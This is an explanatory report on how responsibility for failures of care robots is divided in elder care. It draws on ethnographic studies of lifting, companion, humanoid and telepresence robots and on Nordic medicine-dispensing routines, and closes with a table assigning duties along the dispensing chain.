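# Who is responsible when care robots fail: evidence from elder care and its lessons for AI assistants

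## Care robots and what it means to be responsible for one

A care robot is a device that senses something about a person or a room, decides to some degree what to do, and acts to help care for that person. Nursing homes, home-care services and families use care robots mainly with older people. Governments have promoted these robots largely because care workers are scarce. In Germany, about 3.4 million people needed care in 2017, and 1.15 million staff and four to five million relatives looked after them, according to *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an opinion by the German Ethics Council, an expert body that advises the government and parliament.

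Definitions of a robot differ. The international standard ISO 8373 defines it as a mechanism that moves within its environment with some autonomy, meaning that it can do its job from its own sensing without a person stepping in. Japan's ministries use a broader definition. METI's *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024), an announcement from the economy ministry, lists 16 kinds of device in nine areas, including monitoring systems that may not move at all. Monitoring systems are also among the devices that care providers use most. In figures that Japan's health ministry (2024) attached to the Japanese text of the announcement, 30.0% of providers used monitoring or communication devices, compared with 9.7% for lifting aids and 0.5% for toileting aids. Those figures come from a survey on the 2021 revision of care fees. More recently, Fukuoka prefecture's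 survey of care robots and ICT (2025) found that 18.6% of responding providers had introduced care robots and another 8.9% had partly done so. Only 16.9% of providers replied, and keen adopters may have been more likely to answer.

### What the machines do and how much they decide

Lifting devices do the least on their own. A carer wears a powered frame, or operates a machine that supports all or part of a resident's weight between bed, wheelchair and toilet, and judges how to use the force the motor supplies. Fetching robots operate more independently, following routes through a ward to carry medicines or laundry and getting around obstacles in the corridor. A dispensing robot releases a packed dose at a time someone has programmed. If the dose stays in the tray, the robot typically sends an alert asking a person to check or act.

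Japan's health ministry defines a monitoring device for nursing homes as a system that can watch several residents at once, day and night, detect changes in their condition and notify staff, without relying on residents to press a button or call out. The software therefore determines which changes are reported, and a person has to do everything after that. If no alert comes, staff may not know that a resident needs help.

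Talking and companion robots range from the robot seal Paro, which reacts to touch and sound, to humanoids that recognise speech and faces and pass information to relatives or staff. In 2020 the German Ethics Council thought it unlikely that the more sophisticated social robots would come into everyday use in the foreseeable future. By June 2026 Euronews had reported on two social robots that look after older people in Germany (*Emma und Willi*, 2026).

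"Decide" is a loose word for what a care robot does. A learning robot can find its own way to reach a target, sometimes one its developers did not expect, but people set the target. For that reason, the German Ethics Council holds that only persons can bear responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar position. It argues that a machine can have a task but not a moral or legal duty, and that nobody can properly blame it or sue it. Companies and public bodies can have duties and can be liable.

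### The parties around a robot

Six parties recur wherever somebody puts a robot into care:

- The manufacturer designs and sells the robot, and usually goes on updating it after the sale.
- The care provider is the nursing home, municipality or agency that puts the robot into use. It chooses the device, sets the rules for it and trains the staff.
- Care staff work beside the robot and answer its alerts.
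- Relatives may buy the robot, receive its messages, or help decide for someone who no longer can.
- The older person lives with it, and may welcome it, refuse it or pull out the plug.
- A public body funds care, inspects it, or both.

A public body that pays for monitoring devices and permits smaller staffs has some influence on whether anyone is free when an alert arrives, though it is easy to overlook because it is not present where care is given. According to the health ministry's plan for a follow-up study, Japan's 2024 fee revision added a payment for homes that install monitoring devices and keep improving how they work. The revision also relaxed staffing rules for certain facilities that make advanced use of technology.

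In the handbook *Pflegeroboter* (2018), Stahl wrote that it was unclear how responsibility divides among the designers, vendors and users of care robots, and asked both who is to blame and who is legally liable. Those are two of four separate questions about responsibility.

### Four senses of responsibility

In an invented case, a nursing home uses a robot to bring residents water in the evening. The robot knocks over a walking frame that a resident, Mrs Berg, has left beside her door. She reaches down for it, falls and breaks her wrist. Under the home's rules, the care assistant on duty must keep the corridor clear, but the assistant is two rooms away with a man who has called for help. Staff have twice told the home's director that the robot fails to detect thin metal frames, but the director has kept it in use.

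- Task responsibility is the duty to see that something is done. Keeping the corridor clear was the assistant's task.
- Accountability is having to explain to others what happened and why. It falls first on the nurse in charge, who has to ring Mrs Berg's daughter.
- Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for a bad outcome. Most of it belongs to the director, who knew of the fault and could have stopped the robot.
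- Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. If the sensor was defective, product liability law may place that duty on the manufacturer, even if nobody there was careless.

The question of who was responsible for the broken wrist therefore has four different answers. Porter and colleagues adapt these distinctions from a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Their terms differ slightly from the ones above. They use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, while other writers use it to mean the duty to give an explanation. It helps to keep the two separate, because people can owe an explanation for an accident in which they did nothing wrong.

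Porter and colleagues also give conditions for each sense of responsibility, which show why the assistant is a poor target for blame. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were one of its causes, had a practical choice not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a standard of care that others could expect. The assistant had two duties at once and chose the more urgent. By the framework's standards, the home had assigned the task badly, because a task should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties.

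Tasks can also go wrong in simpler ways. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, lists duties that nobody has assigned, duties assigned to more than one party, and duties that nobody has communicated. For example, if an alert on a ward rings on every carer's phone, they all have the duty to respond, and each may assume that a colleague has gone.

### The responsibility gap

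In Mrs Berg's case, the director is to blame because he or she had been warned. Suppose instead that the robot adjusts its own driving to save battery power, and over some weeks has started driving close to the wall, where residents leave their walking frames. Nobody programmed this behaviour or had noticed it.

Matthias (2004) addresses this kind of case in *The responsibility gap*. On his account, responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual. If the machine works as the manual specifies, the operator is responsible for what it does, because the manual has put the operator in control. If it departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This rule assumes that people can be held responsible only if they have control over what happens and know enough to foresee it. A machine that keeps learning in use weakens both conditions, because its maker cannot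 predict what it will learn from its surroundings and its operator did not choose what it learns. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the growing class of machine actions for which nobody has enough control to take responsibility, so that the traditional ways of assigning it offend our sense of justice. One of his examples is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child.

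Matthias did not think that every accident needs a responsible person. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, he accepted that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. A responsibility gap is more troubling than bad luck because someone ought to answer for the harm, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, whether they are new, and whether they deserve much worry.

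A more immediate doubt about applying the idea to care is that the argument concerns machines that learn on the job. In 2020 the German Ethics Council found that the assistive robots in relatively wide use were fairly simple and limited to a single service. If learning were the only source of responsibility gaps, nursing homes would have few of them, since a machine such as a lifting aid does not learn.

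Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. They argue that gaps also arise with machines that do not learn, because so many people and organisations contribute to the result.

A culpability gap is closest to what Matthias described. Harm occurs, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse because nobody could individually have predicted or prevented it. One example is an avoidable crash of a car with an automated driving system, which involves a driver, a carmaker, software suppliers and regulators.

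In the moral accountability gap, people lose the ability to give one another reasons for what they did, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its result. Similarly, the nurse on the phone to Mrs Berg's daughter can say that the robot hit the frame but can hardly explain why.

A public accountability gap arises when citizens do not get an explanation that a public agency owes them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it partly to outsourcing, which moves discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that the public cannot question. A municipality that runs home care through a supplier's software could be unable to tell its own council how the system ranks alerts.

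The active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong. People who design, buy or use a system may not see that preventing harm is their job, or may see it but lack the skill or motivation to act. For example, a care home director may regard robot safety as entirely the supplier's business. This is probably the kind of gap most relevant to simple care robots, because it can occur with even a basic machine if everyone involved assumes that someone else is checking.

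### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the wrong person sometimes gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and within two weeks a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Elish objects that the public account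 left out these other causes, though she does not claim that the operators made no mistakes.

Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", in which the nearest person bears the legal liability, often because they are the easiest to sue. Care work has the conditions for both. The assistant in Mrs Berg's corridor had a written duty, was physically close and was named on the rota, while whoever chose the sensor was far away. A responsibility gap can make this worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that people who find no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

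### Individual, institutional and political responsibility

The German Ethics Council asks who should take on which duties before a robot arrives. It distinguishes three levels of responsibility.

At the individual level, which it calls the micro level, the carer and the care recipient should decide together whether to use a robot, and the final decision is the recipient's. If the recipient cannot give informed consent, relatives, nursing staff and doctors should help establish what that person would presumably want.

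The institutional, or meso, level covers care providers, developers and distributors. Developers should work from actual needs and not treat residents as a test bed. Providers should train staff, maintain and update the robots, and keep checking that each resident still has a care-related reason to use one.

Politicians, public administrators and the self-governing bodies of the health care system make up the political or macro level. They are responsible for fair access, safety standards, data protection and liability law. The Council warns of an "erosion of responsibility" across all three levels and asks that it always be clear which people or institutions are responsible for a robot's proper use.

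This is a useful way to set out duties, but a coarse one for working out afterwards what went wrong. It puts the manufacturer and the care home on the same level, though they have the most reason to blame each other. The home can say that the sensor failed, and the manufacturer can say that the home set it up wrongly. The individual level is also difficult, because a resident who agreed to a robot has not agreed to answer for its faults.

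### Which evidence counts

Much of the available evidence on how responsibility falls in practice concerns robots that respondents had never encountered. The German Ethics Council acknowledged in 2020 that little was known about the effects of robots on people in care. For public attitudes, it drew on a German survey about a hypothetical, technically mature robot. Three quarters of respondents approved of using the robot to remind people to take medicine, eat or drink, and half approved of using it to help someone to the toilet. *Mensch, Roboter, KI?* (2025) addresses responsibility directly, but it relies on eight interviews with people who nurse relatives at home. The interviews used five scenarios, ranging from purely human care to humanoid robots with AI support.

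Interviews like these are decent evidence of what people expect, including whom they expect to blame, which can matter once something breaks. They are weak evidence of what people do, because someone who has never had an alert at three in the morning cannot report whether they got up. Studies of robots deployed in ordinary care, with real residents or clients, are therefore better evidence of whose job a task was, who had to explain a failure and who took the blame. These studies also need careful reading, because a researcher or technician on site during a trial may be doing work that would otherwise fall to the staff.

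## A lifting robot, a robot seal and a humanoid in nursing homes

James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months as an ethnographer at a Japanese nursing home, watching daily life and talking at length with the people he was studying. During his stay, the home tried out three care robots but kept none of them: a lifting machine called Hug, a furry seal called Paro and a talking humanoid on wheels called Pepper.

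Wright calls the home Sakura, a pseudonym. It was publicly funded and had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a significant physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. Wright was at the home before, during and after the robot trials, so he could compare the work with and without the robots. The trials lasted six weeks, according to Allison's (2024) review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

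Wright's account comes from one observer in one home, and he was not entirely an outsider to the trials, since he attended the meetings where the maker of Hug arranged to lend a machine. His account is still good evidence about hidden work, the unplanned and mostly unrecorded labour that keeps a robot usable. A care record might list a transfer from bed to wheelchair but would probably leave out the walk to fetch the machine.

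### Hug

Staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that they lifted each resident who needed it eight times a day, and that 86% of them complained of back pain. Allison puts the total at 400 lifts a day, which would mean about 50 residents needed lifting, and the share of workers with back problems at 58%. Wright told Danely, a fellow anthropologist, in *Relatives and Robots* that over 80% of the care workers reported back pain.

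Hug was supposed to take over the lifting. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022), a study of the robot in three other Japanese homes, describes how it works. A carer brings the machine against a seated resident's knees and slides a padded arm under each armpit, while the resident holds two handles. When the carer presses a button, the machine moves the resident's chest forward, so that the buttocks rise as the body pivots at the knees, and then brings the resident up to standing. The carer wheels the resident to a bed, chair or toilet and presses another button to lower them.

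Care workers objected to the device almost at once, though its developers had expected them to welcome it, Wright recalled in *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The workers said it looked frightening and residents would dislike it. When they tried it on residents, a couple found it uncomfortable and others said it was fine. The staff concluded that it was uncomfortable and therefore unsafe, and they did not want to use it. They also said they wanted to care with their own hands, and one told Wright that the robot moved residents around "like a piece of luggage".

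Staff also could not leave Hug in a corridor or a bedroom, because a resident might trip over it, bump into its edges or press a button by mistake. They had to fetch the robot before every lift and put it away afterwards. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hundt (2024) adds that the machine was too large for some rooms and hallways and could hold up everyone else in them.

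Wright suggests that carers with bad backs turned down a lifting machine partly because transfers at Sakura were also a time to talk. Carers joked and gossiped with residents while moving them, and the contact was supposed to give both sides *anshin*, or peace of mind. In his book he writes that Hug "threatened the ethical basis of care".

The refusal also bears on responsibility. A carer using Hug is still responsible for getting the resident safely to the toilet, but a motor takes over some of the control. A carer who lifts by hand can feel a resident stiffen or start to slip and can change grip halfway through, whereas a carer using Hug presses a button and watches. Wright does not report that anyone at Sakura feared being blamed for an accident, so that fear probably does not explain the refusal. The staff's stated reasons were closer to the view that moving a resident's body was part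 of looking after that resident, and that they could not do this properly if they handed the lifting to a machine.

Keeping responsibility in this way was bad for residents as well as for the staff's backs. Some residents had said that Hug was fine, but the staff overruled them. Those residents could have gone on using Hug under the German Ethics Council's view that the final decision belongs to the person receiving care.

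Someone is also responsible for the carers' own health, most plausibly their employer. According to the 2022 study, the British health and safety regulator treats mobile hoists as necessary equipment in care homes, whereas Japan has no strict guidelines on when to use them. In a 2014 survey, only 14.7% of Japanese facilities had floor or ceiling lifts, and only a fifth of those used them daily. Staff at Sakura did not use slings either. Without strict guidelines, carers had to choose between a resident's comfort and protecting their own backs.

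#### Whether Sakura gave up too early

*Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) is the best evidence against Wright's account of Hug. It compared a home that had used Hug every day for more than 24 months with two homes that were new to it. Observers followed carers through their day shifts and timed each task, and the carers recorded how they made each transfer.

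In one of the new homes, a transfer with Hug took 4.6 minutes on average in the second week and 3.0 minutes in the fifth. In the experienced home it took 1.5 minutes. Carers in the new home used Hug for 13 of 74 transfers in the second week, and six of those 13 needed more than one carer. Carers in the experienced home used it for 60 of 62 transfers. All eight carers who answered the questionnaire there said it reduced the physical burden, and most said they communicated more with residents when using it. An earlier study by the same team found about 2.4 times as many spoken exchanges during a transfer with Hug as during one by hand.

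That last result is the opposite of what Wright saw, and timing may explain the difference. Carers in the experienced home said that new users need at least two weeks of training to use Hug safely, and the study concludes that the benefits take six weeks or more to appear. Sakura's trials ended after six weeks. In the new homes, too, only one carer said at six weeks that communication had improved.

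The comparison included only ten residents, though, and the team chose the experienced home because it was already using Hug successfully. It included no homes that had tried the robot and abandoned it. The results show that a committed home can make Hug work for suitable residents, but they give little indication of how often homes will succeed.

They also do not show that Hug saves time. A transfer in the experienced home took 2.4 minutes, including fetching the machine and putting it away, compared with less than a minute for most manual lifts. Over the 400 daily lifts at Sakura, the difference would come to about nine hours of staff time. The real difference would be smaller, because many residents could not have used Hug and some manual lifts take two carers. But one machine could serve only three or four people in the busy hours after breakfast and lunch, so Sakura would have needed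 a dozen or more. Hug seems able to protect carers' backs if a home is willing to buy enough machines, train its staff and spend more time on transfers.

### Paro

Paro's inventor meant the robot seal to comfort people with dementia. Staff at Sakura thought it was cute and expected it to need less attention than the other two robots, and for the first few days it seemed to.

Then one man discovered a zip on Paro's underside and kept trying to take the skin off. Staff thought this was dangerous, so they moved Paro to a table he could not reach from his wheelchair in a corner of the room.

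A woman whom Wright calls Ito was harder to deal with. She was fond of animals and grew very attached to Paro. She took it to her room, put it to bed and talked to it, often in tears. Eventually, Wright says, she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. Some staff thought that Paro was "really good for Ito". Others worried that it was making her dementia worse by drawing her away from other people and into a world of her own. The staff settled on watching Paro closely and limiting the time residents spent with it, and quite often they put it out of reach.

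So Paro, which was supposed to keep residents occupied, had given staff the new duty of supervising a resident's relationship with it. Wright notes that other researchers have seen similar reactions to Paro among people with advanced dementia. In one case, a nursing home reorganised its work routines so that staff could observe residents more carefully.

Hundt objects that the staff, and Wright after them, may have misread Ito's behaviour. He points out that nearly everyone in a nursing home is disabled, yet the book describes how residents behaved without examining their point of view. Other residents have found Paro calming and companionable, and Ito may have felt the same. Perhaps the common room was too loud or too bright for her, and the robot gave her a reason to leave it. His main example is autism, which often goes undiagnosed in older people. An intense interest and a need for time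 alone can be ordinary for an autistic person, and pressure to socialise can do harm. If something like this was true of Ito, taking Paro away removed a source of relief and denied her a choice she was entitled to make.

Hundt never met Ito, and he says this explanation might not fit her or anyone else in the book. He also lists Paro's price, the extra work for staff, stigma and the risk of infection as drawbacks unrelated to Ito. His objection does not depend on the autism example being right, because several explanations were possible and, by his reading, nobody had considered them before deciding that attachment was a problem.

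Ito's refusal to eat or sleep without the robot is the hardest part of the case for him. Staff have a duty to see that residents eat, so they could not treat a missed meal as a matter of preference. That duty is a reason to bring Paro to meals, but it does not obviously justify keeping the robot away from a resident who wants to spend the afternoon in her room with it. It is impossible to tell from Wright's evidence whether Paro did Ito more good than harm. Staff were judging her welfare from her behaviour, and restricting her access to the robot also made their own work easier.

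### Pepper

Pepper is a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with a touchscreen on its chest. By 2018 about 500 Japanese care homes were using it for games, exercise routines and simple conversation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). In the same article, a manager at Pepper's maker, SoftBank Robotics, acknowledged that some workers found it difficult to set up.

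At Sakura, staff used Pepper to lead the recreation session. They wheeled it to the front of the room, where it played music and demonstrated upper-body exercises for residents to copy, but most did not. People at the back could hardly see the short robot or make out its high-pitched voice, and a carer had to explain every day what it was. In the end a staff member stood beside Pepper, repeating its words and imitating its movements.

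Pepper also needed Wi-Fi, which the home barely had, and it sometimes broke down. Rebooting it took staff time away from residents. SoftBank had advertised Pepper's ability to read emotions from people's faces, but Wright says customers almost never used this function because it took so much work to train.

Unlike Hug, Pepper was popular with the staff, but Wright worries about what happened to their work. Leading a group of people with dementia through an exercise session takes skill, and a carer who copies a robot no longer uses much of it. The carer had also lost some say over the session but still had to make it succeed. A software company had designed the exercise programme around a routine by the director of a leisure research centre. Even the home's manager could not change much. He wanted Pepper to sing local songs or the national anthem, but the trial model did not let the home choose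 songs.

### The decision to stop

According to Allison, the home's director ended the experiment after judging that none of the robots had saved enough labour. By then his staff had rejected Hug and were often keeping Paro out of reach, so his decision mostly confirmed what they had already decided. They had also found out what the robots cost, and some asked why the money could not be spent on wages.

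The staff were not hostile to technology in general. The home already used iPads for its records and later bought robot vacuum cleaners. Wright's explanation is that nobody wanted to clean the floors, while most staff valued the parts of the job that Hug and Pepper took over.

Wright concludes that the robots shifted human labour to other tasks instead of replacing it. Carers spent less time lifting and talking and more time moving, cleaning, storing and updating machines. Even a few minutes an hour mattered in a home where carers were already running between call bells. He also suggests that robots could only be economical in much larger homes with less skilled and worse-paid staff, perhaps migrants who speak little Japanese. Trials in one home provide little support for that prediction about the whole care system.

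Some of the trouble began with the design process. Before going to Sakura, Wright had spent three months with engineers at a national institute that was running Japan's main programme for developing care robots. He knew of only one visit they made to a care home in that time to meet the people who were supposed to use the devices. The engineers saw care as a series of separate actions, such as moving a person from one point to another, and some did not count the extra handling of a robot as work. This looks like what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap, because nobody had the job of preventing the extra work before the robots arrived, so the carers had to take it on afterwards.

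Other Japanese homes gave up on their robots, as Sakura did. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought care robots, along with people from robot companies, and found substantial evidence that staff and residents had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. According to Marshall's summary of figures from the book, about a tenth of Japanese elder-care institutions had introduced care robots, and fewer than half of the care staff at those institutions found them useful.

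### A robot that worked while someone watched it

Hug and Pepper made few decisions of their own, but Temi finds its own way around. It is a mobile robot with a screen, speech recognition and facial recognition. *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, Vallès-Peris and Domènech, 2026) follows Temi's first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona, from April to June 2023. The home planned to use it for mealtime reminders, news, conversation and a weekly music session. Thirty residents took part, all of them women, and the home had picked the sections where people were in better health. The ethnographer visited about two days a week for five hours at a time and interviewed residents.

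Two roboticists spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining hall, marking where the robot, Temi, could drive and where the furniture stood. After that, nobody could move the tables and chairs much without disrupting its navigation. The roboticists came back only twice, and one caregiver did nearly everything else. She typed dialogue for the robot from a distance while residents were talking to it, dealt with frequent faults, encouraged residents to try it and rephrased their questions so that it would respond. When she and her colleagues were busy, the robot sat idle for long periods.

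One morning she switched Temi on and left it to run by itself while she worked elsewhere in the building. Within minutes a colleague radioed her to come and turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around the room and not responding to commands.

Ramirez-Nethersole argues that autonomy belonged to the whole arrangement of robot, furniture, staff and daily timetable, and lasted only as long as people maintained it. If a robot behaves well because a caregiver is steering the conversation and keeping chairs in place, then she is partly responsible for its behaviour, whether or not anyone wrote this into her job. The project had assigned a nurse to monitor the robot but, as far as the study shows, had not given anyone time to keep it going. Nobody was hurt that morning. If Temi had knocked a resident over, the caregiver who had left the room would have been in what Elish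 calls a moral crumple zone. She would have been the obvious person to blame, although she had not built the robot and could not have known that it would follow someone.

The home soon found that Temi got in the way of other work. In the music session the organiser usually held residents' hands, but with the robot there she had to stay beside it and operate it, so she dropped it from the session. Residents asked Temi when they could go home, or whether it could sing, and got almost no answers. Sometimes the software treated small talk as a request for emergency help. By the end of the seven weeks, Temi mostly stood switched off at the back of the room, and one resident thought it had been lost. Video calls with relatives worked better, perhaps because no carer was already doing that job.

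The study probably understates the hidden work, because staff often expected the ethnographer to help with the robot too, and she acted as a go-between when residents used it. On the other hand, seven weeks may be too short for staff to get used to a new machine, as it was for Hug.

### When staff have time

Overwork could explain much of this. Carers at Sakura were short of time, so almost any new device would have burdened them. A hospital in Austria is a useful comparison because the staff there were not overworked and the unit had enough money.

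*Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives* (Ahlin and Mann, 2025) describes what happened to a Paro called Stella in a dialysis unit, where machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Mann observed the unit for 29 days, about seven hours a day, and formally interviewed five staff and eight patients. The research was about patients' quality of life, and the robot arrived partway through.

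The unit's psychologist had seen a Paro at a presentation by a nearby nursing home and wanted one. When the head of the unit said there was no money for it, the psychologist persuaded a pharmaceutical company to pay, suggesting that the seal might make patients more likely to take their medication. She named the seal after the company. No staff member reported any training. They worked out for themselves when to switch it on, how to talk about it and what it was for. Someone also had to keep it charged and carry it to the patient.

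Only one of the patients Mann interviewed, Frau Hermann, took to Stella. She was 75, lived alone and often saw nobody on days between treatments. Eventually even she stopped interacting with the robot. Ahlin and Mann attribute this partly to the other patients, who had no role in her care but shared the room with her during treatments of around four hours.

The case suggests that spare staff time is not enough, though one hospital patient cannot tell us much about nursing homes. Nobody had decided whose task the robot was or what it was supposed to achieve, and the psychologist, doctors and nurses each related to it differently. Ahlin and Mann observe that, without clear instructions, staff had little to resist openly. At Sakura, by contrast, carers had a definite proposal and could say no. The lack of clarity also makes accountability harder. If a patient's daughter had asked why her mother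 was holding a robot seal that a drug company had paid for, it is not obvious who should have answered.

### When the robot has a clear job

The Canadian experience was more favourable. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* (Ren, Wong and colleagues, 2024) studied a telepresence robot called Double, essentially a screen on wheels, in four care homes and a hospital in British Columbia. A relative calls in from a phone or computer, appears on the screen and drives the robot around the room. Between June 2022 and July 2023, the team held four focus groups and 11 individual interviews with 22 staff in total.

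In the care homes, the robot stayed in a resident's room for two to 12 months, and relatives could call at any hour. Staff liked that families could call without a carer holding up a tablet. Some staff had been afraid of the robot before their training, which lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

The robot still created hidden work for staff, who were asked to clean it, charge it and keep it online. In the hospital, they also moved it to the patient's room ten minutes before each call and returned it to the nursing station afterwards. Staff complained about the robot's weight, low volume and small screen, unreliable Wi-Fi, and a lack of technical support and staff. In one home, one staff member looked after 25 residents at night. The researchers sometimes interviewed staff individually because a site could not spare more than two at once.

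These interviews probably give too favorable a picture, because the team recruited staff who were actively involved in introducing the robot and supplied training materials and regular check-ins that an ordinary purchaser might not get. Still, Double did one thing that families wanted, and a relative supplied the intelligence that Temi's software had lacked in the music session. Someone had to operate the robot, but much of that work had moved to the relative, who was glad to do it.

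Residents had less control. They could end a call with a button on the screen, but the family member ended every call. Ren and colleagues do not say whether residents had wanted to stop sooner. Many had dementia, and some may not have understood that they could end a call. A carer who is no longer in the room cannot notice that a resident has had enough, so a robot that frees staff from supervising can also remove a check on how other people treat the resident.

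Australian research suggests something similar. Ren and colleagues cite interviews by Yuan and colleagues with Australian aged-care staff, who thought that social robots could improve their relationships with residents but found them hard to clean well enough to control infection. In another Australian study, by Zhao and colleagues, many residents could not use communication technology alone and had to rely on staff, which added to the workload. Both studies report what staff thought and experienced, but neither includes a timed comparison to show how much work a robot adds or saves.

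Together with Wright's observations, the studies suggest that hidden work is a normal part of using care robots, at least in the first months. They do not support the stronger claim that robots always leave carers worse off. Hug in the experienced Japanese home and Double in Canada each had a narrow job, and their users had time to learn it. The amount of extra work also depends on whether anyone has planned for it. If a home budgets an hour a day for charging, moving and explaining a robot, the manager can see that work and judge whether the robot is worth it.

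### AIREC and lifting without a carer

Engineers are trying to build robots that could lift a person without a carer operating them. A November 2026 report described AIREC, a humanoid under development at Waseda University in Tokyo, moving a 15 kg dummy from a bed to a wheelchair in a laboratory.

This is a harder task than Hug's because the robot has to put its arms around a body and carry it without anyone positioning the machine. But the dummy weighed only about a third as much as a typical resident in the 2022 study of Hug, where most weighed 40 to 50 kg or more. A heavier body puts more force on the robot's joints and on the person's skin and ribs. Unlike a dummy, a resident may also panic, grab a bed rail, or have a sore shoulder they forget to mention.

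How well a care robot performs also depends on its setting. In May 2026, Asia Times described demonstrations in which staff had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, engineers stood ready to step in, and sometimes a person remotely controlled some or all of the robot's movements. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain, examines how such robots come to look reliable and safe before they are. The Barcelona home gives an idea of what can happen without that support, even though Temi only had to drive around.

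To work unsupervised, AIREC would need to lift people of full weight safely, many times a day, in unprepared rooms. It would also have to recognise when it should not lift. Carers make that judgement when they use Hug. They exclude residents who cannot sit up, check that the knees are against the pad and stop if something looks wrong. Moving a light dummy does not test any of this. For now, a home that used such a robot would still need a carer beside the bed who could react quickly enough to stop it.

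## Medicine-dispensing robots in Nordic home care

Home care services in the Nordic countries put medicine-dispensing robots in older people's homes to replace visits made mainly to give someone tablets. Unlike a lifting robot, which still needs a carer beside the bed, a dispensing robot is worth having only if the carer does not need to visit.

In Päijät-Häme, a region of southern Finland, 257 home care clients (15.3%) had a medicine-dispensing robot in 2022, according to Nordic Welfare Centre's *Assessment of climate and social impacts*. Innokylä's *Lääkeautomaatit kotihoidossa* (2025) reports 300 dispensers, 13.8% coverage and 21,518 doses for one Finnish home care service in June 2025. Several suppliers were selected in Sweden's first national procurement of dispensers, which ended in early 2026, according to iZafe Group's *Dosell Awarded Framework Agreement in Sweden's First National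 Procurement*, a press release from one of them. Municipalities and regions can now order under the framework agreement, according to iZafe Group's *Dosell AB signs framework agreement with Adda*.

### How the machine works

*Home care professionals' experiences of successful implementation, use and competence needs* (Turjamaa, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual Finnish arrangement. A pharmacy packs the tablets for each dosing time into a separate bag and sends two weeks' worth to the home care service. A nurse or carer loads the bags into the robot. When a dose is due, the robot plays a sound signal and a spoken instruction, and shows written instructions on its screen. If the client ignores several reminders, the robot locks the dose inside and notifies home care.

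The client presses a button on the Evondos robot, a Finnish model common in the region, to release a bag of medicine. A central computer system connected wirelessly to the robot records each bag and passes alerts along a list of contacts. Each alert stays active until someone resolves its cause, according to Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues (2017) in *An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients' Medications*.

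Staff set the dosing times and how long the client has to respond, so the robot makes few decisions. It can detect that a bag has left the machine, but not whether anyone has swallowed the tablets.

### One missed dose

In an invented case, Mr Lind is 84, lives alone in a Swedish town and has become forgetful. His tablets are due at eight in the evening and can be collected from the robot until nine. One evening he falls asleep in the bedroom with the door shut and does not hear the robot in the kitchen. Thomsen, Hardt and Jensen raise this problem in *Evaluation of Medication Robot Through Participatory Design Methods*, though they interviewed only one Danish home carer and a student playing an 82-year-old.

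The next steps follow *Evondos Larmhantering* (2023), the alert routine of Växjö municipality in southern Sweden. At half past eight, 30 minutes before the time runs out, the system texts or rings the home care unit's alert phone. Home care staff answer it from 7:00 to 21:30, and a night patrol has its own phone for the remaining hours. The carer rings Mr Lind and, if he answers, reminds him to take his tablets. If he does not answer, the carer must drive to his home and, if it is past nine by then, take out the dose and hand it to him. If he answers from a friend's house, a nurse decides whether he should skip the dose or take it when he gets home. A nurse also checks the system every day for unresolved alerts.

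Failures can occur at every step in this chain. Municipal routines mostly establish who is assigned each task, but not who deserves blame or who pays. The last two columns below therefore apply the definitions from Mrs Berg's case, and the answers would depend on the facts.

| Link | What can fail | Who could notice | Task responsibility | Accountability | Blameworthiness | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
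| Pharmacy packs the doses | A wrong tablet, or a roll that predates a change of prescription | The nurse who checks the roll | Pharmacy packs, nurse checks | Nurse to the client, pharmacy to the nurse | Whoever packed or checked carelessly | Pharmacy or care provider |
| Carer loads the robot | The roll jams, or the carer inserts it wrongly or forgets it | The carer, or home care through an alert | Trained carer | Carer to the nurse | A careless carer, or a manager who sent someone untrained | Care provider |
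| Robot reminds the client | The client is asleep, out or confused, or has unplugged the robot | Home care, through an alert | Client takes the dose, nurse judges whether he still can | Nurse | Often nobody for a single lapse, but a nurse who ignored repeated ones | Care provider, if the assessment was negligent |
| Robot locks the dose | The compartment jams or stays open | Home care, through an alert | Manufacturer supplies a sound machine, care provider replaces a broken one | Manufacturer to the care provider | Anyone who knew of the fault and left the robot in use | Manufacturer, if the robot was defective |
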